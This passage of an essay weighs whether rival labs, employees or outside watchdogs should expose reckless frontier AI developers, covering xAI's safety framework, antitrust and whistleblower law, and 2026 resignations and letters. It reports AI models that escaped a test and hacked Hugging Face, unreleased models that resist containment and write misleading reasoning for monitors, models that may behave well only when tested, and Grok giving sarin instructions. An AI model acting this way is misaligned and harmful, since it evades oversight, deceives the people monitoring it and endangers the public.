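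Critics remained dissatisfied after xAI published the documents. The blogger ailabwatch criticized them in detail in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post that first appeared on the forum LessWrong. To address the risk that a model pursues its own aims, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK before release. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo keeps living woolly mammoths. The benchmark counts a lie if the model's answer differs from the one it gives when asked neutrally. The blogger objected that this measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with secret aims. The blogger added that a model with such aims could behave well whenever it suspected a test. The threshold was also very lenient, because evasive answers don't count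 as lies and a model could therefore meet it while almost never answering honestly.

The blogger also doubted xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated thief without government backing. On the day xAI made that claim, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. According to the model card, Grok 4 had strong safeguards against misuse, but in the following days the model complied with a plain request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin. About a week later, it refused. The blogger received no reply from xAI.

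So the company went from publishing nothing to publishing documents that outsiders could scrutinise, and at least one safeguard improved. This was a real but modest gain. Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, but Grok's troubles continued. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, has since reported on a lawsuit by four people who say that Grok made sexualised images of them without their consent.

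### What a rival gains and loses

The table shows what three kinds of rival might expect from publicly accusing a reckless developer. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Expected effect on the accuser | Large rival with a recent lapse | Large rival with a clean record | Small newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers won from the accused firm | +40 | +40 | +15 |
| Lower chance of an accident that discredits everyone | +10 | +10 | +1 |
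| Public alarm about the whole industry | −30 | −30 | −3 |
| Counter-attack by the accused firm | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| Exposure of the accuser's own lapses | −40 | −4 | −1 |
| Total | −40 | −4 | +2 |

The accident figure assumes that the accusation cuts the chance of a disaster from 5% to 4%, and that a disaster would cost a large rival $1 billion. Shared reputation appears twice in the table because an accusation may prevent an accident but may also frighten customers away from all AI products. For a large rival, the table assumes a 50% chance of losing $40 million to a counter-attack, such as a lawsuit or subpoenas like those OpenAI served on several of its critics. A large accuser would lose $80 million if journalists found a comparable lapse at its own firm, and the table puts the chance of that at 50% for the firm with a recent lapse and 5% for the one without.

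On these figures, only the newcomer would speak up, although it probably knows the least about frontier models. Without the customers, it would keep quiet too. If a disaster would also cost the public $20 billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $200 million to the public, but the accuser receives none of it.

The result depends on how much an accident would cost. If a disaster would cost a large rival $5 billion, even the firm with a recent lapse would break even by speaking up, and the one with a clean record would come out well ahead. For a company as valuable as Anthropic or Google, $5 billion may be too low, and a rule that made firms pay for one another's accidents would raise the cost further. The assumption that an accusation would lower the risk at all is weaker. If it would not, a shared reputation only gives firms a reason to stay silent.

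A rival's own lapses matter because few developers have a spotless record. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a model card only weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Three months later, Barak, who was working for OpenAI, criticised xAI for not having one. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google "have issues" too, but wrote that they at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. The distinction is reasonable, since a late report is a smaller failing than no report for a company's most powerful model. But Marks had to make the concession to be believed, and a company's lawyers or publicists would be less willing to make it about their own employer.

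The same consideration may explain why Anthropic did not attack OpenAI, its main competitor, in 2026 after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the incident at length and warned that a more capable swarm of AI agents could have caused catastrophic damage. But he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. This response may well have been honest and wise, but it is also what one would expect from a firm whose own record would come up as soon as it accused anyone else.

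A careful developer can gain some of the benefits in the table without accusing anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy, but his account shows why a developer might prefer recruiting a rival's candidates to denouncing the rival, since it gains staff and gives the other firm nothing to sue over.

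### The problem of motive

If a rival speaks up to win customers, the public has reason to discount what it says. Suppose one developer in five is reckless. A disinterested critic accuses 40% of the reckless developers and 4% of the careful ones, so about 71% of the critic's accusations are true. A commercial rival, which profits whether or not an accusation is true, accuses 80% of the reckless developers and 40% of the careful ones. The rival exposes twice as many reckless developers, but only a third of its accusations are true. These figures are invented, but in general private gain produces more accusations, and unless something restrains the false ones, each accusation is weaker evidence of recklessness.

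Musk's campaign against OpenAI is an example. He helped found OpenAI, later started xAI to compete with it, and sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The case bore on safety because the nonprofit structure was supposed to stop profit from overriding the public interest. Musk sought $150 billion, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His companies' other suits were plainly commercial. In their *Complaint* of August 2025, X Corp. and xAI accused OpenAI and Apple of locking up markets to protect their monopolies. xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and a federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*).

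Musk's motives were probably mixed. Nolan pointed out that Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014, years before he had an AI company to promote. But anyone who wanted to ignore his accusations against OpenAI could cite xAI's interest in winning or its failure to publish its own safety reports. The jury's verdict did not show that OpenAI was careful, because the jurors were not deciding whether it was.

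Smaller firms have the same difficulty. In September 2026 Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety, with the unusual charge that they were exaggerating the danger. He told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the technology had plateaued, that labs had trained their models to produce the frightening behaviour, and that talk of doom supported their valuations before they sold shares to the public. Both companies insisted that their fears were real and came from private tests of models Sharka had never seen. AI progress during 2026 plainly contradicts the claim of a plateau. Outsiders find it harder to judge what the labs' leaders sincerely believe, and there Sharka's commercial interest counts heavily against him because, as VandeHei noted, Domyn sells competing systems.

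Marks also worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card, so readers did not need to trust him. A rival's accusation is most useful when it points outsiders to evidence they can check. It can rarely prove recklessness, because that requires evidence from inside the accused firm.

### What the law allows

An accused firm can sue a rival for defamation. In the United States, it has to show that the rival published a false statement of fact that harmed its reputation. If the firm counts as a public figure, it also has to show that the rival knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Courts generally protect opinions that rest on true facts the speaker has disclosed. Calling the lack of a report "reckless" was probably safe. Marks took a larger risk when he wrote that other labs at least did something to assess safety and document the findings,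 and that "xAI does not". Some readers would take this to mean that xAI had run no tests, a claim Hendrycks called false. Barak was more cautious, saying only that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. A critic in England would have to be even more careful, because the defendant normally has to prove that the statement was true.

A company that puts the accusation in its marketing also risks a lawsuit under the Lanham Act. This federal statute lets a firm sue over false or misleading claims about its products in a competitor's advertising, generally without showing that the competitor knew they were false. A researcher's personal post is much less likely than a sales campaign to count as advertising, so companies have another reason to leave criticism to their staff.

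Antitrust law matters when rivals want to act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a lab that independently criticises a competitor or pauses its own work has made no agreement. But several labs might agree to stop training new models until all of them, including a careless competitor, adopt some precaution. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of agreements between competitors. They condemn agreements to limit output without this weighing, and a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

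Safety may not be an acceptable defence either. When an engineers' association banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic AI risk more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. The features that would make a pause credible, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

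This complicates the idea, from the missing hero dilemma, that everyone who benefits should share the accuser's burden. Rivals would probably run less legal risk by jointly funding truthful research into a competitor's safety than by agreeing to pause, since the research would not limit output. A pact to stop supplying or working with the competitor would be riskier, because courts sometimes treat group boycotts as harshly as price-fixing. Jointly asking the government to act is safest, since American courts largely exempt lobbying from antitrust liability.

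Lawyers disagree about how far antitrust rules prevent cooperation on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI firms needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as letters in which regulators respond to a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

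Rival developers' motives are also a problem. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

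### The September 2026 antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok nationwide. ABC News reported that they claim the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei called for coordination and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They argue that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

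None of the four companies had commented when the news broke, but two of their leaders had already taken positions on the legal question. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work.

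No court had ruled on the suit by early December 2026. The plaintiffs face an obvious difficulty in proving an agreement, because the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and four executives who publicly endorse the same idea may not have promised one another anything. Even a weak suit can still affect behaviour. A lab acting on its own can denounce a reckless competitor without any antitrust risk, but it will need legal advice before asking other labs to join in anything more binding than a petition to the government.

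## The view that employees should speak up

Employees often know who decided to skip safety tests and what warnings that person had read, because they run the tests, sit in the meetings and receive the messages. A charge of recklessness is hard to prove without this evidence, which a rival lab doesn't have, even if it can see that a safety report is missing.

Employees also see models that nobody outside can examine. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people at both companies have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, outside researchers couldn't test those models, and employees would be almost the only people who could see how the models behaved.

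Employees can know things about a problem that outsiders cannot, even when outsiders notice it first. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the victim caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*. But Hugging Face had no way of knowing what precautions OpenAI had taken or who had approved the test. In other industries, most people who expose wrongdoing are insiders. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied were insiders.

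### What an employee risks

Employees who leave lose their salary, but the shares they forfeit are often worth more. Developers typically grant shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages as long as they stay. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. Resigning after two years forfeits $2 million. At Polborn's figure of $10 million for a life, a purely selfish researcher would give up that $2 million only to cut their own risk of dying by at least 20 percentage points, though a little concern for strangers would again change the answer.

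Anyone who resigns loses unvested shares, even if they say nothing publicly. Speaking out therefore adds only the consequences of the accusation for an employee who has already decided to leave, but one who would rather stay also risks losing their salary and shares.

An accusation can also ruin friendships and references, especially in an industry that Beri and Baker describe as tight-knit. But criticizing one developer may not hurt someone's prospects at another, though a person who accuses several at once has fewer potential employers left. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety research, said when he resigned in 2024 that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar.

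Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. An employee on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Because employees sign confidentiality agreements, a company could sue them for disclosing the internal results that would make an accusation convincing. Whistleblower laws protect some of these disclosures, mostly reports of lawbreaking.

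Retaliation can be hard to prove. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was part of the reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A colleague could not have known who was right, but might well have been discouraged from raising concerns with the board.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

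In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned, whereas departing employees usually lose only unvested shares. The agreements also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

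Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity he was risking was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all.

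On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and the law did not yet cover many of the risks from AI. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

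Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had dropped the threat to vested equity by then, but those four still had jobs and unvested shares to lose.

### The 2026 letter, resignation and leaks

Two years later, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies signed a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), under their own names. They published it on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI research deliberately. The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

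The letter accused no company and asked none to slow down immediately, so it was not a confrontation. Employees also risked little by signing a letter their boss had signed. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need ways to coordinate. This matters if Timur Kuran is right that people hide their views when they think they are alone in holding them, since every signatory could now see more than a thousand others. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own.

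On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and published seven posts on X, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received.

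Two senior colleagues backed him that night while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI's launch of Grok 4 the year before, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

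Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately to a request for comment from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to paddo, Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress.

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her unnamed sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that some wrote misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson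 said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

| Who spoke | Whom they criticised | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI | His job; he also risked most of his family's wealth but kept it |
| Thirteen "Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | AI companies in general | Little directly; six hid their names |
| More than 1,300 letter signatories, July 2026 | Nobody | Probably nothing |
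| Coxon, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | His job and all his Anthropic shares; he kept his OpenAI equity |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Anthropic (Hubinger) and AI developers in general (Marks) | No reported penalty |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing while they stay anonymous |

Coxon did lose something, but less than he might have. He told Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Its shares start to vest after six, so he would have secured some by waiting another two. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, which answers the charge that such warnings are marketing.

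### Whether the first speaker made it easier for the next

Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at frontier labs since 2023, and wrote that support from current staff set it apart. Hubinger and Marks spoke up within hours, which looks like Granovetter's model of crowds, in which one person's action prompts others who were waiting for someone else to act.

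Amodei had signed the July letter, and Pachocki had warned the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, so senior staff could probably already voice their fears safely. In that case, Coxon gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak but little extra protection. Both confirmed his claim that developers fear their own technology, but neither repeated his charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

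Amodei's reply probably did more to protect the next speaker, because a company can hardly dismiss people for repeating what its chief executive has endorsed. Hubinger still held his post in late November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). But that protection covers only general statements about danger. Mills's sources anonymously criticised their own executives and described how unreleased models behaved, eleven weeks after Coxon's thread. Some may also have noticed the online campaign against critics that followed his resignation.

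The better evidence that one speaker can help another comes from 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign agreements under which a former employee could have lost vested equity for criticizing OpenAI, and his refusal and the reporting around it led the company to change the rule. Coxon accused OpenAI of irresponsibility while still holding its equity. Kokotajlo may have made that safer to do, but this is an inference that depends on the terms on which Coxon left. If it is correct, Kokotajlo reduced the financial risk of speaking for everyone who left after him, including people who had never heard of him.

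### A study of 30 whistleblowers

A few prominent cases are weak evidence of what usually happens to people who report their employers. To look for a broader pattern, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. One list was compiled by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each one, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and press reports and recorded what the person did, why, and what happened to them. They gave many results as ranges because the sources left some cases unclear.

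Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%, including Erin Brockovich, who became famous for exposing pollution by a Californian utility.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, though often alongside others. At least a third bore a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri and Baker knew that whistleblowers like to present themselves as altruists, so they compared several accounts of each case and left a motive blank when they were unsure. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a little concern for strangers outweighs a large personal loss. But it doesn't show how many employees with moral objections kept quiet, and whether there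 are too few accusers depends on that number.

The sample has serious biases, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded and whose cases became well known. Including only well-known cases may inflate the retaliation figure. If companies retaliated against 30% of all whistleblowers, and retaliation made a case three times as likely to become famous, 56% of famous cases would involve retaliation, close to the study's lower figure. Including only successful reports may lower the figure, because whistleblowers whom retaliation silenced before anyone listened would be missing from the sample. With only 30 cases, chance alone could also move the figure by 15 percentage points or more.

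The sample also differs from the workforce at AI developers. Governments employed 43% of the whistleblowers, a fifth of the cases came from the intelligence sector, and the average age was 45. No case involved a frontier AI developer. The study is therefore good evidence that retaliation is common in well-known cases, but an AI researcher can't use it to estimate the odds of suffering it.

Its findings about how people report may apply more widely, since Beri and Baker cite a similar pattern in other research. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. If AI employees behave the same way, many public accusations will follow private warnings that failed. At least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, so a company that ignores internal warnings may discourage some employees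 from reporting at all and push others towards journalists.

### Objections to relying on employees

An employee who resigns loses access to the next set of test results and any say in what the company does about them. If the most worried employees always leave first, the tests will be left to people who worry less. This objection to resigning is stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon was a recent recruit who worked on making models more capable, so he probably had little influence over safety policy to lose. Hubinger would give up far more by leaving, because he leads a team that works on making Anthropic's models safe.

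It is also unclear how much influence Coxon gained. Amodei published his essay four days later, but he had already supported the July letter and might have written it anyway. Two months after resigning, Coxon said in a talk at Stanford that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He also accused the labs of voicing insincere support for a slowdown so that worried staff would not leave en masse. If so, executives fear resignations, and fifty people leaving together might achieve what one could not. Coxon, however, thought that organising nationally and pressing governments to slow the companies down would be more effective.

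Others object that the people who stay are compromised. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger believes that AI may well kill everyone and still works for a company that is building it. He could answer that the technology would be more dangerous without people like him, but outsiders have good reason to discount that answer, because he would need to believe something like it to keep his job. They have less reason to doubt him when he says Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, because that admission embarrasses his employer. Warnings about AI's power may raise a developer's valuation, as Sharka alleged, but it is harder to see how a company gains when its head of alignment science says it doesn't know how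 to make the technology safe.

The most damaging objection is that these warnings allege no specific misconduct. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, took them seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, but a regulator could not open a case on that basis.

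General warnings can still help show that a developer was reckless. If its own senior researchers put the chance of human extinction above 10%, it can't later claim it didn't know about the danger. The remaining question is whether the risk is justified. Employees have no special authority on that question, though they may know whether executives seriously considered it.

Specific charges have had clearer results. Coxon's thread reached an enormous audience, but it is still hard to name a decision it changed. The report on OpenAI's exit agreements concerned a written contract that anyone could read, and the company changed the terms within about a week. The comparison is not quite fair, because rewriting a contract is far easier for a developer than slowing its research. But an employee who can name the test that managers skipped and the date they skipped it gives a journalist or regulator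 something to check, though that detail may also help the company identify who talked.

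## The view that outside researchers and campaign groups should lead

A developer can't fire outside researchers and campaigners, and they have no shares in it to lose. They can also put the same questions to every company, whereas few employees have worked at more than one lab. The Midas Project, a small watchdog run by Tyler Johnston from Oklahoma, has tracked which developers kept the promises they made in Seoul in 2024. The Future of Life Institute grades developers against one another in its AI Safety Index. A company that does badly in a comparison like these can dispute the criteria, as Mistral did, but it can't easily claim that the critic has a grudge against it alone.

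Outsiders can also be more specific than most of the employees who spoke up in 2026. That February, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the release lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's published framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework and the model's system card were both public, so anyone could read them and judge the dispute.

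Watchdogs funded by donations also offer a way out of the missing hero dilemma, because the people who would benefit from an accusation can pay somebody to make it. Donors can still free-ride on one another, but a few rich ones may give enough on their own, as Olson would predict. A group that intends to criticise companies for years also has a reputation to protect, so a false accusation would hurt it more than it would hurt someone who speaks once and leaves the industry. However, donors who already fear AI may reward alarming claims, in which case a campaign group can profit from a false accusation much as a commercial rival can.

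### What outsiders need from developers

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards has to try to get around them, and developers' terms of use often forbid this. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that the risk of account bans and lawsuits discouraged good-faith researchers from doing such work. Developers sometimes close critics' accounts. The image company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he got its model to produce near copies of film frames, as he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). That dispute concerned copyright, but a safety researcher could lose access in the same way. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites them.

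Outsiders may also depend on developers for money. In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for safety research, and Anthropic gives some researchers free use of its models. Two of the field's largest private donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock market listing in November 2026 made it easier for them and their staff to turn shares into donations. A safety group may therefore have reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if the company has never funded it.

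Political campaigners also seek money from people who work at AI companies. Gizmodo reported that a new group led by the former congressman Brad Carson would probably get some of its money from Anthropic's executives and employees, though not from the company. Carson said he was also talking to donors at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading backer of a rival group, Leading the Future. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Carson's side in February 2026.

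The prospect of a job also ties outside researchers to AI developers. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent nonprofit, before he joined Anthropic. A young researcher who hopes to make the same move may be nearly as cautious about criticizing developers as an employee who wants to keep a job, and whistleblower laws rarely protect people who only hope to be hired.

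These ties show that developers could put pressure on outsiders, but not that any researcher has softened a finding. People who worry about AI may go to work for Anthropic, or invest in it, because they already think well of it. Some critics are also much less exposed to pressure than others. The Future of Life Institute received a very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, so it can probably criticize every AI company without endangering its funding.

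### The OpenAI subpoenas

Financial independence did not protect the institute from OpenAI's lawyers. In American civil cases, lawyers for either side can generally issue a subpoena, without first asking a judge, that orders outsiders to hand over relevant documents. The recipient needs legal advice whether it complies or objects. If it objects that the subpoena goes too far, the lawyers have to ask a court to enforce it.

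OpenAI used this power in 2025 while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits, all of which had criticised OpenAI, had received subpoenas: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

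Encode had a staff of three and had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI had asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, and Calvin conceded that those questions were defensible. But the company also asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

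Johnston received a similarly broad demand. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee with whom The Midas Project had discussed the restructuring. A demand like this can frighten people who are never subpoenaed. An employee thinking of talking to a watchdog in confidence now has to consider whether the employer's lawyers could obtain the messages.

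OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. OpenAI had some basis for asking, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But it is hard to see what Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill would reveal about Musk. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

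Encode objected to the demands, and Calvin wrote that OpenAI never replied. He also wrote that a magistrate judge had rebuked OpenAI for how it gathered evidence in the Musk case more broadly. No court appears to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits went too far, and the jury that rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 did not need to consider that question.

A subpoena can do harm even if the recipient hands over nothing. Johnston reported that insurers would not cover The Midas Project because of its subpoena. Without insurance, a watchdog has to pay its own legal bills if a company sues it over a later accusation. Seven more subpoenas in a case of that size were a trivial expense for OpenAI.

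Whether OpenAI meant its subpoenas to intimidate anyone is still in dispute. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the safety groups Zeff spoke to called them an attempt to intimidate critics, and said the same of comments that week about safety advocates' motives by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted asked for anonymity to protect their groups from retaliation. The two men who complained most prominently were not silenced. Calvin went on lobbying, and Johnston made his SB 53 allegation against OpenAI four months later. If the subpoenas did deter criticism, they probably deterred people who have not been publicly identified.

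### The MisAnthropic Statement

Critics of Anthropic tried to reduce the danger to any one accuser by signing a statement together. They published the three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public. They say it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and condemn its "reckless attempt to amass power".

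Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, says that Hendrycks's nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the statement. The press release, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the centre only as one of those who "joined" a coalition. But the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says the centre led the effort, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre.

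Constantin reported that the centre made three charges in more detail. It said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. It also said that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first two charges are fairly easy to check against Anthropic's prospectus and successive versions of the policy. Judging the third depends on what one thinks of the bills. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written. He found it stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he doubted that it was better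 than passing nothing.

It is unclear whether Anthropic replied to the statement, but it had already answered part of the charge. When the company changed its policy in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. Askell and colleagues anticipated this defence in 2019.

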